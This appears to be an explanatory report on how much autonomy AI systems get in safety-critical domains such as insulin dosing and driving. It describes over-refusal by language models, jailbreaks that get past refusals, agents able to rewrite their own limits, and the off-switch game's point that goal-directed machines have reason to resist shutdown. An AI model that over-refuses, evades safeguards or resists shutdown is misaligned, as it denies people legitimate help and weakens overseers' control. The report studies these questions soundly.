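# Restricting AI, Granting It Autonomy, or Pairing It with People in Safety-Critical Work

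## The choices between a restricted system and an autonomous one

A safety-critical domain is work in which an error can cause death, serious injury or large irreversible damage. Medicine, driving, aviation and weapons are the usual examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in all of them. Anyone who deploys an AI system in such a domain has to decide how much it will be able to do, how much it may do without asking, and what people will still do. Designers can restrict what the system does to limit the harm it can cause, let it act alone, or have a person and the system both shape the same decision, which researchers call human-AI collaboration.

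These domains differ in how much time is available as well as in how severe the consequences are. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) ranks applications by their consequences, with film recommendations at the bottom and medical, legal and financial advice in the middle. At the top are "life-critical systems" such as pacemakers, self-driving cars and military systems, which have to act fast and whose effects may be irreversible. Medical advice is in the middle because a doctor often has time to reflect or consult a colleague. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022), however, counts medicine as life-critical. Both placements are defensible, since hospitals make both slow and fast decisions, and a person can contribute far more to the slow ones.

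### Capability and autonomy

A system's autonomy is the extent to which it may act without a person's approval or intervention. People often confuse autonomy with capability, which is what the system can do, because developers tend to give their most capable systems the most freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as clicking through a website or running code, as well as producing text. They can change how often the agent has to stop and ask without changing its model, tools or surroundings. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy, while a weak one can run unattended if the task is simple enough.

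Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

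Capability has two components that a designer can set separately. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence, in a narrow sense, is how well it does a given task. A chess program is highly intelligent at chess but has no generality and hardly any autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner has plenty of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. Systems with high autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to control, so lowering any one of the three helps, though more with some dangers than with others. A self-driving car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and intelligent but not general. There would be no need to fear that it would escape human control, but it could still kill a pedestrian.

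### Forms of restriction

Capability restriction means making a system unable to do something it could otherwise do, or not allowing it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of the methods for general-purpose AI, which differ a good deal in what they leave intact.

Two of these choices reduce what the system is able to do. The first is to remove knowledge or skills from a model. Developers can leave virology papers out of its training data, for instance, so that it is less useful to someone planning a biological attack, or they can try to suppress the knowledge after training, which is called machine unlearning. Filtering the training data seems more robust. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective as later defences at stopping someone from retraining a model for harm, whereas current unlearning algorithms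 are often fragile and can damage other abilities. The second choice is to build a narrow system from the start, such as a program that only reads electrocardiograms.

The remaining methods leave the ability in place and put something in front of it:

- Refusal. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Determined users find ways round this: one initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.
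- Limits on action. Sandboxing means cutting off the ways in which an agent can directly affect the world, for example by blocking it from posting to the internet or editing a computer's files.
- Limits on access. A company can let customers send requests to a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Claude 4, or it can publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4. Publication is irreversible.
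- Delayed release. A developer can give auditors full access first and then open the model to progressively larger groups, looking for faults at each stage.

Much of this toolkit guards against people who want to do harm, but hospitals and airlines worry more about honest mistakes. Narrow systems and limits on action provide most of the protection against those. Bengio and colleagues call sandboxing effective but note that it does not suit applications where the system has to act directly in the world. Much safety-critical work requires such action; an insulin pump, for example, is useless if it cannot release insulin.

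### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with more or less help from a computer. Their ten levels, in the form that later became standard, run as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
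2. It lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always reports.
8. It acts, and reports if someone asks.
9. It acts, and reports if its own program selects the event for reporting.
10. It acts and takes no account of the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves the most attention because it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. If they are busy or asleep, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system goes ahead with the action. Engineers and lawyers draw roughly the same boundary between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who watches while the system acts and can step in.

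Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers should consider four functions, each with its own degree of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A system for reading scans might gather and analyse images with no human help but leave the decision and the treatment entirely to a doctor, and no single level on the ten-point list describes that. Sheridan wrote in the same year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Levels caught on anyway, and the Society of Automotive Engineers, for example, grades driving automation on a single scale from 0 to 5.

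Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents defines each level by the user's role instead of the machine's. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit what it produces or take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and may be unable to take over directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that somebody has marked as consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

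Feng and colleagues think the operator level suits high-stakes expert work, and they reserve the observer level for a few situations, such as a sealed test environment or material so complex that human involvement would add errors. They worry that a disengaged user at the approver level may approve requests without checking them. The term "approver" can mislead, because approvers in their sense see only the exceptions. A person who must approve every action is close to an operator on this scale, since operator-level agents also wait for permission before acting on their own suggestions.

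They also propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which a given agent may run. Their suggested test starts with no human help, adds help step by step, and records how much the agent needs to reach a set score. This fits poorly with their own definition, which separates autonomy from capability. An agent that passes unaided gets the top level, so the test measures something close to capability. A hospital would want to know how much supervision a system gets as well as how much help it needs.

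### Control and automation as two dimensions

All these scales are based on the assumption that a person's control shrinks as the machine does more. Shneiderman rejects this and treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions, with a good design often high on both. A digital camera sets aperture and focus and steadies the image, while the photographer chooses the scene and when to take the picture. A programmable thermostat automates the heating and gives the householder better control of the temperature.

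The two dimensions make four regions. Cameras belong in the one where both are high. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control, since there is no time for anyone to intervene. Playing the piano involves high control and low automation, which people like. Mousetraps and land mines are low on both. Shneiderman says that combining high automation with high human control is "often, but not always" the goal, and that low human control is fine for airbags if engineers design and test them with extreme care. Two more regions, at the edges, are bad because they have too much automation or too much human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates these as over-automation and over-control, each with its own risks.

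Some later writers are stricter. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) relabels the automation axis as autonomy and treats the whole region of high autonomy and low human control as a problem. Its example is trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader could react. The rule seems too sweeping, since it would also count airbags as a design fault, though they have to deploy before a driver can react.

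The two-dimensional picture removes the trade-off between human control and automation for a system that involves many decisions, because people and machines can control different things. Shneiderman describes this division using "time frames of control". In an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the aircraft from minute to minute, ground controllers and airline managers alter flight plans by the hour, and managers settle maintenance by the week. More automation in the engines does not reduce the pilots' control. But the trade-off returns for a single decision at a single moment. If the pilot and the software disagree about whether to push the nose down, one of them has to prevail. The ten-level list is a fair description of that single contested decision, but it is misleading when people apply it to a whole aircraft.

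### One dosing assistant, five designs

To see how these distinctions work together, suppose a hospital wants software to help manage insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin leaves the patient's blood sugar dangerously high, and too much can kill within hours. A sensor under the skin measures blood sugar every five minutes, and a pump delivers the insulin. The hospital could buy any of the following.

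| Design | What the system does | Who decides what | Sheridan-Verplank level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | Shows a few permitted doses when a doctor asks | The doctor picks the dose and a nurse gives it | 3 |
| Adviser | Reads the whole medical record and proposes one dose | The doctor approves or rejects every dose before the pump runs | 5 |
| Adviser with veto | Announces a dose and delivers it ten minutes later | The system picks the dose; a nurse can stop it in time | 6 |
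| Bounded controller | Adjusts the pump every five minutes, within limits, and reports each change | The doctor sets the target and the limits; the system picks doses inside them; a nurse decides outside them | 7 inside the limits, 1 outside |
| Unsupervised doser | Sets the target, the doses and the end of treatment, and keeps a log | The system picks everything; staff can read the log or switch it off | 8 |

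The adviser and the unsupervised doser could run on the same general-purpose model, in which case they would have the same capability and differ only in autonomy. The bounded controller might be a short program that handles only insulin and blood sugar, with far less capability than the adviser but far more autonomy.

The bounded controller also has a higher autonomy level than the adviser with a veto, but many doctors would still feel more in control of it. They know that no dose can exceed the ceiling they set that morning, whereas the veto protects the patient only if a nurse is looking at the screen during the right ten minutes. This is a version of Shneiderman's argument that a hospital could act on, and it depends on whether the limits are good.

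Deferral means that a system passes a decision to a person instead of acting. The bounded controller does this when the sugar reading falls too low and the pump stops and calls a nurse. The handover is the moment when control changes hands, and it can go badly if the nurse has to work out in a hurry what the pump has been doing for the past hour. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those on which its makers built or tested it. If they tuned the controller on adults with ordinary diabetes and the ward admits a patient on high-dose steroids, which raise blood sugar, the doses may be wrong while every reading stays inside the limits, so nothing triggers a deferral. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. A nurse who has not worked out an insulin dose for two years may discover the loss only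 at a handover.

### When a pairing counts as an improvement

These shared arrangements are often called "human-AI teaming", a term that covers very different things. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as how much the members depend on one another and who leads. They found five distinct types, from an AI assistant to a group of equals. In one study, a person and a face-recognition system decided who could enter a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a simulated reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one type apply freely to another. They would also distinguish "teaming" from looser collaboration, while Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates at all. This report uses "human-AI collaboration" for the whole range.

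Pairings of people and AI are judged by two standards. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Complementarity is stricter and means that the human with AI does better than either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes the same distinction and calls the stricter standard synergy.

Suppose, in the dosing case, doctors alone choose the right dose 80% of the time, the adviser alone 90%, and doctors with the adviser 86%. This is augmentation, because the pair does better than doctors alone, but not complementarity, because it does worse than the adviser alone. Over 1,000 decisions, the pair makes 60 fewer errors than doctors alone and 40 more than the adviser alone. A hospital that only compared its doctors' accuracy before and after they began using the adviser would report a success and miss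 those 40 additional errors.

The missing four points could arise if the doctors overruled 60 of the software's 900 correct suggestions, getting those cases wrong, and corrected only 20 of its 100 wrong ones. They would then get 840 plus 20, or 860, cases right, compared with 900 for the software alone. To beat the software, the doctors would have to correct more errors than they introduce.

Some of those 80 accepted errors may be due to automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. In other cases, the doctor may have had no such evidence. Bengio and colleagues regard human oversight as essential in some safety-critical applications, but they name automation bias as one of its main limits, along with the speed of some decisions, which leaves no time for human review.

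Accuracy also counts all errors equally, but some insulin errors do more harm than others. If the 20 suggestions that the doctors corrected were tenfold overdoses, and the 60 they made wrong left patients with slightly high blood sugar for an afternoon, the hospital would be right to keep the doctors reviewing suggestions even though they lower accuracy to 86%.

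## Arguments that restriction and autonomy each do harm

Many people favor human-AI collaboration because they reject both alternatives. They argue that restricting AI does harm because people continue to suffer from errors in current practice, and that letting AI act alone does harm because nobody is there to stop its errors. They conclude that a person and a system should share the work. Both objections hold for many systems, though with more exceptions than the people who make them tend to admit. The conclusion also depends on the person being able to do their share, and there are serious reasons to doubt this.

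### The cost of waiting

People also die under current practice. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then the top U.S. road-safety official, who told a 2016 symposium that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die while everyone waited for perfect self-driving cars.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, built a model to compare policies for allowing self-driving cars on the roads. One policy allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the stricter policies wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* covers 500 scenarios, which differ in when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve. The permissive policy could prevent thousands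 of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the model, that policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

An invented example shows why the result is so lopsided. Suppose present practice kills 100 people a year, a system available now would kill 90, and a better one, ready in three years, would kill 50. Over five years the possibilities look like this:

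| What happens | Deaths over five years |
|---|---|
| Wait three years, then use the better system | 300 + 100 = 400 |
| Use the present system now, replace it in three years | 270 + 100 = 370 |
| The same, but early use brings the better system a year sooner | 180 + 150 = 330 |
| The same, but early use delays the better system by a year | 360 + 50 = 410 |
| A scandal ends early use after one year and delays the better system by two | 90 + 400 = 490 |

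If early use does not change when the better system arrives, waiting is worse, because ten more people die each year for three years and nothing is gained afterwards. Waiting can save more lives only if early use slows improvement or causes a backlash. Each year of delay in the better system means 40 more deaths (90 minus 50), so early use leads to more deaths overall if it delays that system by more than nine months. Compared with waiting, early use saves 30 lives if it goes smoothly and loses 90 if it causes a backlash like the one in the last row. Early use is therefore the better bet as long as the chance of such a backlash is below one in four.

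Kalra and Groves assume that early use speeds improvement, because cars improve faster on the road than in a laboratory. This is plausible for cars, which record their own mistakes, but less so for a medical system whose errors may take months to appear, or one that a hospital has bought on a ten-year contract and doesn't want to replace. Any estimate of the chance of a backlash is mostly a guess. In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the service. Competitors kept operating, so the backlash in that case fell mainly on Cruise.

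The figure of 90 could also be wrong, because it has to be estimated before the system is in wide use. If the true figure were 110 and a regulator needed a year to find out and withdraw the system, ten more people would die. That is tolerable next to the 30 lives that might be saved, but only if someone is counting deaths carefully and has the power to withdraw the system. The model cannot establish that any actual car is 10% safer, which would require crash records.

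Another objection is that a system can change who dies even as it reduces the total. If deaths fall from 100 to 90, the system might have saved 60 people and killed 50 others who would have lived. The families of those 50 have a grievance that isn't visible in the total. That is a good reason to compensate them, but a weaker reason to reject the system and let ten more people die every year, because the 60 never agreed to be killed by drunk or tired drivers either.

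### Refused users and worse tools

Restriction can also harm people who have good reasons to use a system. If a model cannot tell whether a toxicologist or a poisoner is asking a question, it has to help both or refuse both. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues gave language models 250 harmless questions, many of which contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Developers have worked on this fault since Llama 2, but the problem remains wherever harmless and harmful requests look alike.

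Biology is the hardest case at present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists "crazy aggressive bio filtering" among the measures that have lost the AI company Anthropic business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the filters in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, saying that trials of how much the models help would-be weapon makers gave worrying results and that the company has blocked possible attempts at misuse. If he is right, the filters are justified even though they block some biologists, though the company could block fewer by checking who its customers are. Filters also prevent misuse only when they are running, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters did not cover those chats for eleven months, up to April 2026.

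The claim that refused users will turn to worse tools holds only if they can reach another tool and that tool is worse. Both are likely when a hospital blocks an approved chatbot and its doctors have a free one on their phones. The second condition is less clear for insulin pumps. In the 2010s, people with diabetes who were tired of waiting for manufacturers wrote and shared their own software to link glucose sensors to pumps. The US Food and Drug Administration warned against unauthorised systems in 2019, after a patient using one had an insulin overdose. But *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in which users of an open-source system kept their blood sugar in the target range for 14 percentage points more of the time than people with ordinary sensors and pumps. The delay had pushed patients towards a tool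 that was riskier for some users but, on average, considerably better than what their doctors could offer. This is stronger evidence that waiting does harm than that refused users end up with worse tools.

### What goes wrong when a system acts alone

Critics of autonomy often begin by arguing that software can spread an error quickly and widely. A nurse who misreads a chart harms one patient, but if a hospital group runs the same dosing software on 2,000 pumps, a bad update can give 2,000 patients the wrong dose on the same night. Repair is also fast, because one correction fixes every pump, while retraining 2,000 nurses might take years. Whether scale helps or hurts therefore depends on how soon someone notices the error. A hospital can avoid most of the danger and keep much of the benefit by trying each update on 20 pumps first.

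Some errors are irreversible. Nobody can take insulin back out of a patient, although a nurse can give sugar if there is still time. Surgeons make irreversible errors too, so this is a reason for anyone to take care, but it counts especially against autonomy because it rules out the usual way of improving software, which is to let it fail and then correct it. It can also make waiting the safer choice. Suppose the system that kills 90 people a year in ordinary use also carries a one in 1,000 chance, over its three years, of a single failure that kills 40,000. That adds 40 expected deaths, which puts the expected toll above 90 a year and outweighs the 30 lives that early use would save. Three years of good records would probably contain no sign of this risk.

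The objective may be wrong too. If engineers set an insulin controller to keep a patient's average blood sugar at 8 millimoles per litre, a fairly normal target on a ward, it can meet that target by holding the level at 8 or by letting it swing between 13 and 3. At 3, the patient may be confused or about to faint. People also follow badly written targets, but a doctor who saw those swings would know that nobody wanted them. A minimum permitted reading solves the problem here, but engineers can set such limits only for dangers they have thought of.

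Finally, it may be unclear who is responsible for what an autonomous system does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. The maker of a learning system cannot fully predict what it will do, and the user cannot fully control it. This seems the weakest of the four complaints, because legislators can decide who answers for a machine, although they may act slowly or draft the law badly. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way a car drives itself, and places duties on the company behind the driving system.

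In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) combine several of these worries into a general rule that the risk to people increases as users cede more control to an AI agent. The rule does not hold for all machines. Airbags are an exception, and so would be any self-driving car that killed 90 people where human drivers kill 100. But the paper defines a fully autonomous agent more narrowly than its title suggests, as one that can write and run its own code beyond the limits its developers set. The rule is much more convincing for such an agent, because nobody can list in advance what it might do. For example, minimum and maximum doses would not constrain an agent that could rewrite the program containing them.

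Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. A false alarm in June 1980 supports their view. A faulty computer chip made American warning displays show a large Soviet missile attack, but officers had a few minutes to check the satellites and radars and found that these had detected nothing. Mitchell and colleagues add that the balance of risk and benefit depends on the task and on the kind of human involvement. That qualification is important because many supervisors have neither a separate source of information nor time to check it.

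### Building systems that do not act

One way to avoid these dangers is to build a very capable system that has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and other researchers proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world from data and answer questions about them, giving probabilities instead of taking actions. People could use it to speed up science, to help build more intelligent AI more safely, or to check what other AI agents propose to do. To check an action, it would estimate the chance that the action causes serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the chance were too high.

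Such a system is hard to keep free of goals because its answers to questions can still influence the world. If training rewarded it for predictions that came true, for instance, it might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio's group would therefore use a fixed training objective that does not depend on what happens in the real world after the system answers. They would also limit some questions to counterfactuals, which ask what would happen if nobody acted on the answer.

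Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had answered proposals of this sort years earlier. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems which only compute and advise, with people approving and carrying out every action, will lose to systems that act. It gives the economic reason that an agent does not have to wait for a person, so a firm whose software acts will beat a firm whose software advises. It also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments and decides how to use its computing time will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them, and that models become more agent-like as training makes them more effective.

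The economic half has held up well. AI companies now sell agents as a main product, and according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's article, Anthropic's Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. The claim about intelligence is more doubtful. Much of what today's models can do comes from learning to predict a huge, fixed body of text, so an agent may be a fairly thin layer over something closer to a tool.

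Even if Gwern is right on both counts, the argument is about what people will build, not whether agents are safe. Competition is also weaker in much safety-critical work than in software. A company needs a regulator's permission to sell an insulin pump, even if its pump acts faster than a rival's, so a non-agentic adviser could survive there if the regulator insisted on one. But using the adviser to check an agent's actions reintroduces some autonomy. When a rule blocks an agent's dose at three in the morning, no person is involved in the decision, and a blocked dose can also harm a patient.

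### Restriction at the frontier

The companies that build the most capable models face the same dispute on a larger scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast would be reckless. The harm of restriction is personal for him, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

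Anthropic publishes assessments of the risk that its models will do catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing ends their developers did not intend. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to mid-July, and The Next Web reports that the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

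The METR review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. If the verdict is right, the models were acceptably safe in roughly the way that a weak dosing program is safe, because they could do only limited damage. Nobody had chosen that limit as a safeguard, and each new generation of models loosens it. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities as models grow among the report's limitations. A company in this position can hold capability back until its other protections improve, or go ahead and hope they improve in time.

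Amodei then chose to hold back slightly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. One reader asked below the post whether the company might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs, which the announcement does not rule out.

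*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model used produces a slightly low figure. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expected more from a separate measure, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. It estimated that if Anthropic did this throughout the coming acceleration, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation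 of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is more a check on the calculation than an independent forecast. They say the delays are short because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

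The stated purpose of the training delay, however, was to have better security and alignment in place before training began, so the number of days by which it postpones dangerous capabilities is a poor measure of whether it worked. That number is a fairer measure of the waiting periods, which Amodei wants as a speed limit. Gould and Bostock quote him as hoping that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", but by their figures these proposals would gain far less time than that.

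Critics want a much larger slowdown than Amodei has offered. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects the alignment problem to take many years to solve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

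They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make such systems safe and whether rivals would also stop. The second question doesn't arise in the invented waiting example, because a regulator there could make everyone wait. If a rival goes ahead anyway, a company that restricts itself loses some influence over how the technology develops and may protect few people.

### From two harms to collaboration

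Even if restricting AI and granting it autonomy both do harm in some piece of work, it does not follow that people and AI should share it, because sharing can do more harm than either. Suppose human drivers on a road network kill 100 people a year and software alone would kill 90. In a shared design, the software drives until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then gives the driver two seconds to take over. Deaths could rise to 110 because such situations are rare and drivers have stopped watching the road.

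The argument depends on an unstated premise, that people can do their part. To prevent a death that the software would cause, a supervisor has to notice the error, know what to do instead, and have the time and the authority to do it. If each of these four conditions is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are met, the supervisor prevents about 41% of the deaths, or 37 of the 90. If each is 50% likely, the supervisor prevents about six. Any deaths caused by the supervisor's mistaken interventions have to be subtracted from these totals. In the 50% case, the shared system does worse than the software alone if those interventions kill more than about six people a year.

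Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why these odds tend to be poor. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

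Taking over is also hard, because operators lose skills they don't practice and need to know the recent state of the process to act well. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators came to work 15 minutes or more before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. When an alarm calls an operator to a failing machine, the operator has had no such preparation and will probably find the machine in an unusual condition, since that is why it failed. Better automation fails less often, which gives the operator less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

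She based her argument mostly on existing psychology and industrial practice, and later researchers have tested her claims in experiments. She suggested two remedies, practice on simulators and a period of manual control in each shift, but both cost money that the automation was supposed to save. Her argument is weaker against designs in which the person works on every case. A doctor who approves each insulin dose, for example, gets plenty of practice at judging doses, though perhaps not at working them out from scratch.

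If the person fails, they may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, and she develops it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In her account, the human operator of a complex system absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Early accounts focused on the operators' errors, but the panel had not shown them the valve's actual position, which was the information they most needed.

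Elish draws on a few well-known accidents, so she cannot say how often this happens. Still, her point weakens a common argument for adding a person, that somebody will then be answerable, because the operator who is blamed may have had no real chance of preventing the failure. Adding a person can even make the work more dangerous if the manufacturer expects the operator to take the blame and so spends less on design.

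Governments often write rules that assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms public bodies use. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some insist that officials may overrule the software, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could do the job these policies assign to them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm.

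Green writes mostly about public administration, such as courts and welfare offices, and his conclusions may not carry over to a hospital ward where a doctor knows the patient. There are also reasons to keep a person involved besides catching errors. For example, someone who loses a benefit may be entitled to explain their case to a person. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a say before an agency went ahead.

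Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law of the kind Green criticises. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output, and to disregard or reverse that output or stop the system. The article names automation bias as something they should stay aware of. For systems that use faces or other features to identify people at a distance, it generally requires two people to confirm each match separately. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

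Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act exempts military systems and leaves cars and aircraft largely to separate laws, so among safety-critical domains, Article 14 affects medicine most directly.

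The article addresses Bainbridge's problem more directly than the older policies in Green's survey, since it requires that people be able to intervene as well as permitted to. But it sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors they must catch. The maker of a dosing system could supply a stop button, a clear display and a warning about automation bias without anyone measuring how often a nurse on a night shift presses the button in time.

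## Formal models of when a machine should obey, defer or act

A stop button protects a patient only if the nurse presses it when the machine is wrong and leaves it alone when the machine is right. The machine also has to stop, which is less certain if it is capable of bypassing the button. Researchers have studied both problems with mathematical models, most of which involve one person and one imaginary robot. They can use these models to work out exactly when the robot should leave a decision to the person, but the results depend on assumptions that may not hold in a hospital or a car.

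### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed to remove that reason with a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure exactly what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows what the action is worth to her, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

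If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to her is never worse than the other two choices, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. But a robot that is certain of the action's value learns nothing from her, and if it thinks she might make a mistake, it does better to decide alone.

Whether the robot should defer depends on how often the person misjudges the action. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she misjudges it with probability e. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, or 10(2p − 1). Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the action goes ahead when it is good and she judges it correctly, or when it is bad and she misjudges it. Deferring is therefore worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e on average, or 10(p − e). This beats switching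 off only if e is below p, and acting at once only if e is below 1 − p.

At p = 0.9, acting is worth 8. Deferring is worth 8.5 if the person errs 5% of the time and 7 if she errs 20% of the time. Deferring to someone who is right 80% of the time would make this robot's results worse, because the robot is already right 90% of the time.

In safety-critical work, a bad action usually costs more than a good one gains. With p still at 0.9 and a gain of 10 from a good action, the averages are:

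| Loss from a bad action | Act | Defer, e = 0.05 | Defer, e = 0.2 | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 100 | −1 | 8.05 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −91 | 3.55 | −12.8 | 0 |

The robot should consult even the person who errs 20% of the time if a bad action causes a loss of 100. If the loss is 1,000, the robot should switch off unless it has a better supervisor, because this person would let a bad action through in 2% of all cases, which is too often for a loss that large.

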